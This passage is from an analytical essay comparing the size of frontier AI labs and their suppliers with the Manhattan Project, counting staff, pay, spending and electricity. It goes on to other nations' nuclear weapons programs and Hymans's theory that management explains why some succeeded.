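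The last argument for this view is that a lab can keep its secrets among fewer people. Groves had to protect a secret across several sites and tens of thousands of workers. A lab has to protect its training methods and the file of numbers that training produces, and a few hundred people can hold both. Chip suppliers and builders need to know almost nothing about the model. Control can rest with even fewer people. Nolan reports that Anthropic's seven cofounders hold most of the power in the company through a special class of shares.

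This view is weakest on secrecy. A small group may be easier to guard, but each leak from it does more damage. Someone who stole the plans for the K-25 uranium enrichment plant would still have had to build it, while someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Researchers also change employers often and take their knowledge with them. The work requires large sites too, and one with 220,000 chips is hard to miss, although the many data centers that other companies are building for ordinary reasons may make it less conspicuous.

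A more basic limit on the argument from purchasable inputs is that a lab can buy only what someone agrees to sell. Anthropic rents from a competitor, and nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Those arrangements work as long as all sides profit. A government that wanted a frontier model but could not import advanced chips would have to make its own, and its project would start to look much more like the Manhattan Project in 1943. The small staff is therefore partly a result of where these companies are and whom they can trade with, rather than a fixed property of the technology.

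### Rising headcounts

One objection to this view is that the labs are growing quickly. Anthropic's staff grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year from the end of 2024 to September 2026. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* used earlier data and estimated annual growth factors of 3 for Anthropic and 1.7 for OpenAI, which would give them 14,000 and 7,400 employees in 2027. OpenAI's reported plan would take it past 7,400 in 2026. At either of the two rates for Anthropic, its staff would match the Manhattan Project's peak workforce by about the end of 2029.

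That is unlikely to happen, because the same arithmetic would soon have Anthropic employing more people than any company ever has, and fast growth from a small base nearly always slows. But the growth so far still counts against the view. More than half of the increase was in technical staff rather than in roles such as sales, with technical staff rising from around 570 to around 3,000 on the figures above.

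It remains unclear whether frontier models now require those people. A company with Anthropic's income can afford to run many experiments at once, build products in several fields and hire ahead of its needs, and it would probably do all this even if a team a third of the size could train the model. Competition also encourages this. The number of people a successful company chooses to employ is therefore an upper limit on the number the task requires.

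Anthropic's hiring is also modest by wartime standards. It added a net of about 200 people a month over those 21 months. Hanford hired more than 9,000 people in a single month of 1943, more than Anthropic has ever employed at one time, but it also had to keep replacing workers who left.

There is little sign of turnover like Hanford's at Anthropic. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), but growth alone would produce about that figure. A company whose staff grows 2.7-fold a year will have hired half of its people within the past eight or nine months, even if nobody leaves. Having so many newcomers strains any organization, though in a different way from the high turnover at Hanford.

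### Extreme pay

The labs' pay suggests that people who can do this work are very hard to hire. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but the *New York Times* also reported that summer that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

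Those offers went to a few stars, but company accounts show that ordinary employees are expensive too. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Anthropic's personnel costs are more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The filing supports that number. Dividing $3.152 billion by six months and 5,300 people gives about $99,000, which is a low estimate because the company had fewer than 5,300 people for most of that time.

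"Wages" is a misleading word for this money, though, because most of it is shares. For OpenAI's London staff, £168 million went on shares and £87 million on salaries, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a digest of a *Guardian* report. At Anthropic, stock-based pay was at most about $2.3 billion of the half-year's total, judging by the difference between its operating loss and its adjusted profit, which excludes such pay. The rest comes to at least $27,000 per person per month.

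According to BriefTea, OpenAI's London staff received 58 times the earnings of a typical full-time worker in Britain. The Manhattan Project had no comparable pay gap. Salaries above $9,000 a year needed special approval, and that threshold was only about three times a common laborer's pay at Hanford.

On this view, hiring scarce talent is a different problem from organizing a mass workforce, so these sums don't show that frontier AI is as demanding as the bomb was, with the demand shifted from numbers to quality. A company can hire a researcher for $250 million with one contract and one desk. Hanford's 43,800 builders needed beds, meals, buses and police, and someone had to manage all that. At Oak Ridge, Roane-Anderson needed about as many people to run the town as Anthropic has on its technical teams.

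Frontier AI does take a much smaller organization than a nuclear weapons program, but the difference in size makes it sound easier than it is. A government can train welders in months, and in wartime it can order technically skilled soldiers to a laboratory, as the US Army did for the Manhattan Project. It can't do the same with people who have already led a large training run, because there are few of them and most work for a handful of companies. For a state or private group starting from nothing, a shortage of 50 such people could be harder to overcome than a shortage of 5,000 electricians.

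It is uncertain how scarce the talent is, and pay is a poor measure of scarcity. The average cost of an OpenAI employee in London more than doubled in a year, from £1.1 million to £2.3 million, though employees' skills can't have doubled. Much of the pay is in shares, so a rise in the company's value could account for much of the increase, as could rivals' bids for the same people. A single national program with no domestic competitors might get similar work for much less, as the Manhattan Project did. According to Anthropic's page for applicants, about half of its technical staff had no experience of machine learning before they joined, and about half have doctorates. This suggests that many able people could learn the work on the job, as long as someone who already knows it teaches them.

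## The view that AI is the larger project once suppliers are counted

Others consider Anthropic's 5,300 employees a small part of a much larger enterprise. They argue that since the Manhattan Project's count includes the people who built its plants, a fair count for AI has to include the people who make the chips, build the data centers and supply the electricity. They conclude that AI is the larger project by that count.

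People who make this argument publicly mostly compare spending. TechRadar (2026), a technology news site, puts the Manhattan Project at about $36 billion in today's prices and the Apollo moon program at $250 billion to $300 billion, and reports that AI spending has overtaken both. investingLive (2026), a news site for traders, describes AI infrastructure as the largest non-war project in history, at $900 billion to $1.3 trillion for 2026 alone. Its comparisons need checking, because one places that sum above the GDP of every country except the United States, although the economies of China, Germany and Japan are all far larger.

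The research firm TS Lombard makes a more careful version of this claim. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the firm expects AI and data centers to take about 2 percent of American GDP in 2026, and the buildout to overtake the nineteenth-century railway boom as the biggest infrastructure project in the country's history.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

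The labs' own accounts already go some way toward supporting this view.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | About $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Adjusted costs | $20.9 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of $2.5 billion |

OpenAI's results come from investor documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, repeated them. Anthropic's results come from its amended registration filing, which Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

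The two companies' adjusted costs totaled about $35 billion in three months, nearly TechRadar's figure for the whole Manhattan Project. The adjusted figures understate both companies' costs because they leave out pay in shares. At OpenAI, that pay came to another $2.6 billion, according to "OpenAI's quarterly revenue surges nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, but losses are still widening" (title translated), an article on the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie (2026). Anthropic's adjusted costs also leave out about $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity.

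Most of the rest goes to suppliers. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, the Chinese business news site Caijing (2026) reported in "Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion". About $5 billion of that went on compute bought at short notice, which Anthropic told investors costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that to one supplier, Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of the audited statement. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget.

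Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to its spending. Its net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter was mostly an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into its shares. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion by the autumn and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), raising $79 billion before fees, more than twice TechRadar's figure for the Manhattan Project. Including shares sold by existing holders, the offering totaled a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

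Anthropic had used little capital relative to the size of the buildout because its suppliers put up the money for the data centers, and it pays them out of its revenue. In exchange, it has made purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion, according to the amended filing, up from the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz gave in October. Anthropic also expects to make $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments not included in that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These payments stretch over years, and Anthropic can make them only if its revenue keeps growing.

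Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Some of the work that now counts as a supplier's job would then move inside the lab.

### What the compute is for

Only a small part of a lab's compute goes into the training run that produces a named model. Using investor documents that journalists had seen, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for inference (running finished models for users). The documents recorded $1 billion of research compute as a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled that $1 billion in its research estimate for 2024.

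Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released over roughly the following year. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch assumed used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The cost ranges from $130 million using all the low values to $1.2 billion using all the high ones, so any single figure for this run is very uncertain.

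The central estimate for all the final runs is just under $500 million, or 9.6 percent of the research and development compute. The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the stock market filings of two smaller Chinese developers to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

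The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. But all three spent most of that money working out what to train, much as the Army paid for several ways of making fissile material before it knew which would work. Comparing the Manhattan Project with the cost of a final training run therefore leaves out about nine-tenths of the research compute and all of the staff.

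### Earlier estimates of training cost

The standard study of these costs, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covers only models released up to the end of 2023. It priced 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

The researchers' preferred method estimates the cost of a training run by adding the price of electricity to the value the chips lose during the run. Chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year because better ones keep arriving. A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip time by the price of renting chips from a cloud company, and its estimates are about twice as high on average. For only four models, the researchers also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and research staff.

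Cottier and colleagues based their staff estimate on contributor lists. For GPT-4, they started with the 284 people in OpenAI's report and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of full-time work on the model, which is equivalent to perhaps 60 full-time people. Across the four models, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs, hardware for 47 to 64 percent, and energy for no more than 6 percent.

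GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million by the preferred method, far less than the bomb cost. Buying the hardware for that run would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much. The larger figure is more comparable to the Manhattan Project's accounts, because the government bought its plants outright and charged their full price to the war years.

Cottier and colleagues found that training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a lower growth rate, 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025, for the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers. The two rates are compatible because training runs were also getting longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year, so each run used up more of its machine's life. Together, the 1.9 and 1.4 rates imply that the cost of a run grew by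 a factor of about 2.7 a year. The supercomputer study also cites rising staff costs as a reason for the gap, but that can't be right, because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and energy.

The balance of spending seems to have shifted from personnel toward compute since then. In the first half of 2026, personnel accounted for 26 percent of Anthropic's combined spending on personnel and compute, which is below the bottom of Cottier's range. The two measures differ, since Anthropic's counts sales staff under personnel and the cost of serving customers under compute.

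### The companies that own the data centers

The biggest sums are in the capital spending of large technology companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what four of them planned to spend in 2026, as of the end of October. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

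As recently as February, the same four companies planned to spend about $650 billion for the year, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). A decade ago they spent $31 billion a year.

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI (Amazon also builds warehouses, for instance), but the total leaves out everyone else who is building data centers. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to almost 1 percent of world output or about 3 percent of American GDP. TS Lombard's figure is $800 billion, with more than 80 percent of it in the United States. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak and Apollo at 0.8 percent, so the AI buildout is much larger than either,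 even relative to the size of the economy.

Spending equal to a given share of GDP does not necessarily add that much to GDP, because money that an American company spends on imported chips adds nothing directly to American output. Axios warns against mapping any one company's spending onto the national accounts, and gives as the relevant yardstick the $4.3 trillion that all American businesses invest each year. The four companies' plans equal about 17 percent of that, but some of their money goes abroad. Epoch AI avoids this problem by using national statistics where it can. It adds up spending on data center construction, networking equipment, and the amount by which spending on computers exceeds its earlier trend.

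Including suppliers can also mean counting the same money twice. When OpenAI pays $50 billion for compute, the cloud companies use much of it to recover the cost of data centers that already appear in their capital spending. An accurate total includes either the labs' payments for compute or the cloud companies' spending on data centers, but not both.

### Electricity

Power use is a useful check because it doesn't require converting 1944 dollars. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rented had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, though a rival's estimate deserves some caution. The wartime power lines into Oak Ridge could deliver 0.31 gigawatts, about a sixth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

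The American grid now generates roughly 500 gigawatts on average, far more than in 1945. If the 3.3 gigawatts that the two leading independent labs had together at the end of 2025 were all in the United States and ran at full power, they would use about 0.7 percent of that. Oak Ridge, one Manhattan Project site, used a similar share of the country's electricity in August 1945, about 0.9 percent.

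They have probably passed it since. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each lab by the end of 2026. That would come to more than 2 percent of national generation on the same assumptions.

Individual sites are growing too. In mid-2025, Berg and Ho put the planned capacity of OpenAI's first Stargate data center site, in Abilene, Texas, at 3.4 gigawatts across three phases, though they noted that the plans were unclear and changing. A finished site of that size could use more than ten times as much power as wartime Oak Ridge.

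### People at the suppliers

The chip supply chain alone employs more people than the Manhattan Project did. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had about 36,000 employees in January 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, had about 84,000 at the end of 2024. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuits, had about 44,000. Together the three companies employed about 164,000 people, though these figures are around two years old.

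AI data centers need fewer construction workers per site than the Manhattan Project did. More than 6,000 people a day were working at the Abilene site in the fall of 2025, about a seventh of Hanford's peak construction workforce. About 15 sites of that size, all under construction at once, would match the roughly 90,000 builders the Manhattan Project had in April 1944. That many sites is plausible, given that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into data centers each year.

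Data labeling is the hardest part to count. The companies that supply labeled data and expert feedback have small permanent staffs and pay most of their workers by the task. Scale AI, one of the best known, had about 1,400 employees in mid-2025, while its pool of contractors was reportedly about 240,000 in 2023. Such a pool includes people who worked a few hours and never came back. It is therefore much more like the Manhattan Project's 610,000 total hires than the project's peak workforce, and it cannot be converted into person-years without data on hours worked.

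### The objection that suppliers serve everyone

Hardly any of the 164,000 chip workers work only for a frontier lab. TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars, and Nvidia sells to thousands of companies that will never train a frontier model. At Hanford, every builder was working on the bomb project. Adding all the chip workers to OpenAI's staff would be like counting every DuPont employee as Manhattan Project staff because DuPont built Hanford.

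The objection applies even to computers built specifically for AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Google and Meta show where much of the remainder goes. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine learning capacity went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used roughly half of its share to choose which posts and advertisements people see, which has little to do with building the most capable model.

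Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. They depend heavily on how long chips take to go from sale to use. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). If it is six months, about 12 million were running, and every lab's share is a third higher.

The labs' share of the world's computing power is also rising. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent and both rates continued, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth could continue without a transformed economy, but the objection gets weaker each year the trend holds.

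The objection does show that the AI buildout isn't one project. Rival companies are paying for it, and they duplicate one another's work and keep their results secret. Berg and Ho estimate that putting America's AI compute under one organization would give the largest single project four or five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. The Manhattan Project had that kind of concentration from the start. Comparing the whole AI industry with the bomb program therefore compares an industry with a single project, and people who want to know what it takes to build one frontier model need a way to divide the industry up.

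### Assigning part of Nvidia to OpenAI

The usual way to count a supplier's staff is to divide them among its customers by share of revenue. If a lab accounts for a tenth of a supplier's sales, a tenth of the supplier's employees count as working for the lab.

OpenAI mostly rents its chips, so its share of Nvidia's sales has to be estimated from its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, a gain of 1.3 million. The world's stock of AI chips sold roughly tripled to 20 million over the same period, so about 13 million were new, and OpenAI took about 10 percent of them. But nearly all of OpenAI's chips were Nvidia's, while the world total includes chips that Google and Amazon design. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the new capacity, OpenAI's share of Nvidia's output was about 15 percent.

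The comparison also depends on which of OpenAI's activities are counted. The 2024 breakdown suggests that about 74 percent of the company's compute spending went to research and development, and about 7 percent to final training runs.

| Share of Nvidia's output | OpenAI compute that counts | Nvidia employees assigned to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | All of it | 5,400 |
| 10% | All of it | 3,600 |
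| 10% | Research and development only | About 2,600 |
| 10% | Final training runs only | About 250 |

The highest answer is more than 20 times the lowest, and each is defensible for some purpose. The third row is probably the best match for the Manhattan Project, which spent its money on developing a weapon and had no customers to serve.

Suppliers further up the chain add less than their size suggests, because a smaller share of their staff counts at each step. If AI chips bring in 15 to 40 percent of TSMC's revenue and OpenAI accounts for a tenth of those chips, then 1,300 to 3,400 of TSMC's 84,000 employees count as OpenAI's. If TSMC buys a third of ASML's machines, ASML adds only 200 to 600. With all of OpenAI's compute included, 5,000 to 9,000 of the three companies' 164,000 employees count as OpenAI's. Adding OpenAI's own 4,500 or so employees brings the total to about a tenth of the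 Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

That total is too low, since it omits the people who make memory chips, assemble servers, pour concrete and build electrical transformers. Nobody could list everyone involved, but spending gives a rough estimate. The average American worker produces about $190,000 of output a year. At that rate, OpenAI's $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 would support about 260,000 workers. The people behind that compute very likely produce more, because chip companies earn huge profits with few employees. At $1 million per worker, the same spending would support 50,000.

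The Manhattan Project's count of 125,310 workers also seems to omit the staff of ordinary equipment manufacturers, so the same method has to apply to it. Those workers were about 0.2 percent of the American labor force, but the project took 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak. At average output per worker, its spending would have supported about 250,000 people. OpenAI's spending on compute therefore supports between a fifth as many people as the Manhattan Project did and about the same number.

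The AI industry as a whole is a larger undertaking than the bomb in people as well as money. Even if half of the four big companies' capital spending has nothing to do with AI, and each $1 million of the rest employs only one person for a year, the AI share would still employ about 365,000 people, well above either figure for the bomb. The evidence doesn't show that any single lab is larger than the bomb project, even with its suppliers included.

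## The view that size says little about capacity: bomb programs after 1945

The small-organization view and the supply-chain view count different people, but both assume that people and money measure how demanding a project is. Skeptics reject that assumption, and their best evidence comes from the states that tried to build nuclear weapons after 1945. The Soviet Union used well over 100,000 workers, many of them prisoners, while South Africa's weapons team had a few hundred people at most. Both countries built the bomb, but Iraq and Libya did not, even though they had oil money to spend.

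In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a 2012 book on why some of these programs failed, Hymans counts 17 states that launched a dedicated effort to get the bomb. He measures each effort from the decision to pursue a weapon until the state first tests one successfully, adopts working weapons without a test, or gives up.

| Country | Start | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Success | 3 |
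| Soviet Union | 1945 | Success | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | Success | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Success | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Success | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Success | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Success | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Success | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Success | 5 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Success | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |

South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil and Syria also gave up, and Iran's effort was still undecided when Hymans wrote.

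The seven programs that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and those took about 17 years on average. Knowledge and equipment became easier to get over time, so if a program mainly needed those, later programs should have done better. By Hymans's count, no country after the United States has built a bomb in less than four years, although Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized and determined society could join the nuclear club in under three.

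The evidence for the slowdown is thin. The later average comes from three programs that took 5, 18 and 29 years, so one more quick success would lower it a lot. The growing number of failures is better evidence. Hymans concedes that every list of this kind is unreliable, partly because states hide their work, but other researchers' lists follow the same pattern.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet leaders were slow to take the bomb seriously. Their spies had obtained a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible, according to The New York Review of Books, and later learned a great deal about the Manhattan Project. Even so, the leaders felt no urgency when the United States was about to test its first bomb, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary (1995) of the historian David Holloway's research. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the work top priority. Soviet scientists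 tested their first bomb in August 1949.

Much of the labor came from prison camps. In *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Medvedev reconstructs the workforce at each site from archives and survivors' testimony. At the end of 1944 the entire Soviet uranium industry employed about 500 people, because volunteers would not go to the remote Central Asian mines, where donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths. Stalin then handed uranium mining to the secret police, who brought in prisoners with mining or chemistry experience from other camps, along with deported Crimean Tatars. By 1950 the Central Asian mines and plants had 18,000 workers, 7,210 of them prisoners.

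The closest Soviet counterpart to Hanford was Chelyabinsk-40, a plutonium complex in the Urals. In 1948 it had 45,000 builders, including prisoners and soldiers. Hanford's construction workforce had peaked at 43,800. Two countries with opposite economic systems hurried to build the same kind of complex and used almost the same number of builders. One pair of sites could be a coincidence, but the match counts against the view that size means nothing, because headcount in heavy construction seems to follow from the task.

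Medvedev's figures for the five largest groups of workers add up to about 133,000, close to the Manhattan Project's peak. The groups are the Central Asian miners, the builders of Chelyabinsk-40, German prisoners of war in East German and Czechoslovak mines, and the prisoners at two other closed cities. The sum mixes dates from 1947 to 1950, and the true total was higher because it omits the civilian miners in Eastern Europe and most of the scientists and plant operators.

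The Soviet headcount was higher, but how much higher is uncertain. The usual figure, 330,000 to 460,000 people, is an American intelligence estimate from 1950 that Holloway cites in *Stalin and the Bomb*. Most were miners, and construction workers were the next largest group. Americans knew little about the program at the time. On August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

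According to CIA documents quoted in The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, about 60,000 convicts and 25,000 men in labor battalions worked at Chelyabinsk-40 in 1956. That is nearly twice the number of builders Medvedev gives for 1948, but the workforce could have grown in eight years, so the gap doesn't show that American intelligence exaggerated its size.

The Soviet program had so many miners more because of where its uranium came from than because a bomb was difficult to make. The United States had secured ore from the Belgian Congo and Canada, and the miners there are not counted in the Manhattan Project's 125,310. The Soviet Union had to find and mine its own uranium or take it from Eastern Europe. Without the miners, the two programs' staff numbers look much more alike.

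The Soviet case also makes money a doubtful measure, because converting rubles into dollars would not capture the program's coercion or harm to workers' health. Hanford had to pay its builders enough to make them stay, whereas Soviet prisoners could not quit. When 2,292 prisoners at Arzamas-16, where scientists designed the bomb, won their release in August 1948, officials sent most of them to a camp in the Far East to protect secrecy. Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers at Chelyabinsk-40 during the early years, and nobody kept such records for prisoners or soldiers. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004) also describes how haste harmed workers' health.

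### Britain, France and China

Britain took twice as long as the United States to build a bomb, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. An American law of 1946 had cut off its access to research it had contributed to. France took about as long as Britain, although several French prime ministers tried to set aside the decision to build a bomb.

China was far poorer than the earlier nuclear powers and tested its first bomb 19 years after the United States, but its program still seems to have been expensive. The usual estimate, from John Lewis and Xue Litai's history *China Builds the Bomb*, is about $4 billion in 1957 prices up to the first test in 1964. The United States had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, when a dollar bought perhaps 50% more than in 1957, so the two programs cost similar amounts. The Chinese figure depends heavily on how one values Chinese labor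 and materials in dollars.

### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa is the best-documented case of a small weapons team. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) puts the staff at about 70 in the early 1980s and about 230 in 1989, only half of whom worked directly on weapons. About 400 people took part directly over 23 years. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives higher numbers, about 400 at the program's height and 1,000 over its lifetime, presumably because it counts some supporting staff.

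According to the Pretoria figures, an average of 70 people worked on the first explosive device from 1971 to 1980, and an average of 150 worked at the weapons plant from 1980 to 1989. That comes to roughly 2,000 person-years, less than half of what Los Alamos used by August 1945. South Africa built six weapons with that labor, about one every 18 months. The program took only a tiny fraction of the defense budget, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group.

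These totals exclude the people who enriched the uranium, work that employed most of the Manhattan Project's operators. They also exclude nearly everyone at Armscor, the state arms company that ran the weapons plant. Weapons staff made up about 1 percent of Armscor's 26,248 employees in 1989. South Africa was already a major uranium producer, so it didn't have to recruit many miners either. Its few hundred weapons staff can fairly be compared with the staff of Los Alamos, but not with the Manhattan Project's total of 125,310.

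How quickly South Africa succeeded also depends on which start and end dates are used. Barletta and Ellington list official and expert accounts that date the decision to build weapons anywhere from 1973 to 1978. Hymans counts up to November 1979, when the team completed a device for an underground test, but all sources agree that the country had no weapon an aircraft could deliver before 1982. Counting from 1974 to 1982 gives eight years instead of five, about as long as China took.

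Iraq is the usual contrast with South Africa. Accounts of Iraq's program generally put its staff in the thousands, but by the 1991 Gulf War, nine years into the dedicated effort, it had not made enough fissile material for one bomb. Comparing Iraq's thousands with South Africa's hundreds exaggerates the difference, because most of Iraq's staff were presumably trying to produce fissile material, and the South African count excludes that work. A fair comparison would add South Africa's enrichment staff, but nobody seems to have published their number.

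A larger staff didn't guarantee success. Iraq had plenty of people and money but never got past making fissile material, while South Africa built nuclear weapons with a smaller staff.

| Program | People or money | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, all workers, 1950 | 330,000–460,000 | Intelligence estimate cited in *Stalin and the Bomb* | Low: an outside estimate, made with little information |
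| Soviet Union, Central Asian uranium, 1950 | 18,000 | Medvedev | Fair: archival, but covers one enterprise |
| Soviet Union, East German and Czechoslovak mines, 1948 | Nearly 50,000 prisoners of war | Medvedev | Fair to low: rounded, omits civilians |
| Soviet Union, Chelyabinsk-40 builders, 1948 | 45,000 | Medvedev | Fair: a round total |
| Soviet Union, Arzamas-16, end of 1947 | More than 10,000 prisoners | Medvedev | Fair: omits scientists and free workers |
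| Soviet Union, Sverdlovsk-44 enrichment site, 1949 | 10,000 prisoners | Medvedev | Fair: omits free workers |
| China, cost to 1964 | About $4 billion in 1957 prices | Lewis and Xue | Low to fair: sensitive to the exchange rate |
| South Africa, weapons staff, 1989 | About 230 | University of Pretoria | Good: states whom it excludes |
| South Africa, at its height | About 400 | Barletta and Ellington | Fair: boundary unclear |
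| Iraq, by 1991 | Thousands | General accounts | Low: no agreed boundary |

For the other programs, how long they took and how they turned out are better evidence than staff or spending. Israel and India seem to have drawn on their civilian nuclear programs, and India described its first device as a peaceful explosive. Pakistan, Libya and North Korea all got help or equipment from abroad, with very different results.

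### Hymans's argument about management

Hymans attributes the failures to how politicians treat the people doing the work. A nuclear program needs large numbers of scientists, engineers and technicians to be careful for years, and a leader can't achieve that by giving orders. In Hymans's account, well-run programs give the staff ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride.

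Some states are much better placed to do this than others. Hymans puts them on a spectrum between two ideal types. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and professional institutions limit what a leader can do. In a "neo-patrimonial" state, power is personal, so the leader can sack, threaten or promote people at will. Neo-patrimonial leaders tend to interfere in technical work because nothing stops them. Staff then report what these leaders want to hear, and the good ones lose heart or leave.

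Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the program in 1987 and imposed what Hymans considers suffocating political control. China is his main example of success. General Nie Rongzhen, who managed its program, shielded the scientists from Mao's campaigns. Mao's enthusiasm for the bomb helped the program, but Hymans argues that the work went well when officials who favored orderly administration had the upper hand and badly when Mao's faction did.

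On this theory, a larger staff or budget may not help a badly run program and could even hurt it, since a bigger project attracts more attention from the leader. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, agrees that organization and management probably determine whether a state gets the bomb.

### Hymans's critics and the rival explanations

A panel of nuclear specialists made the sharpest criticism of the book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). The reviewers liked the argument about management but doubted that the type of state explains how well a program is managed. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that Stalin's Soviet Union was about as personal a dictatorship as one could find, yet it ran the second-fastest program in history. The United States, which ran the fastest, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of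 government capacity that Hymans uses.

Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, disputed the argument about Iraq. Saddam largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blamed the program's scientific head for a poor technical choice and for keeping colleagues from talking to one another, and thought Iraq lacked trained people and industry. The same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. China had more political interference than Iraq and still built a bomb.

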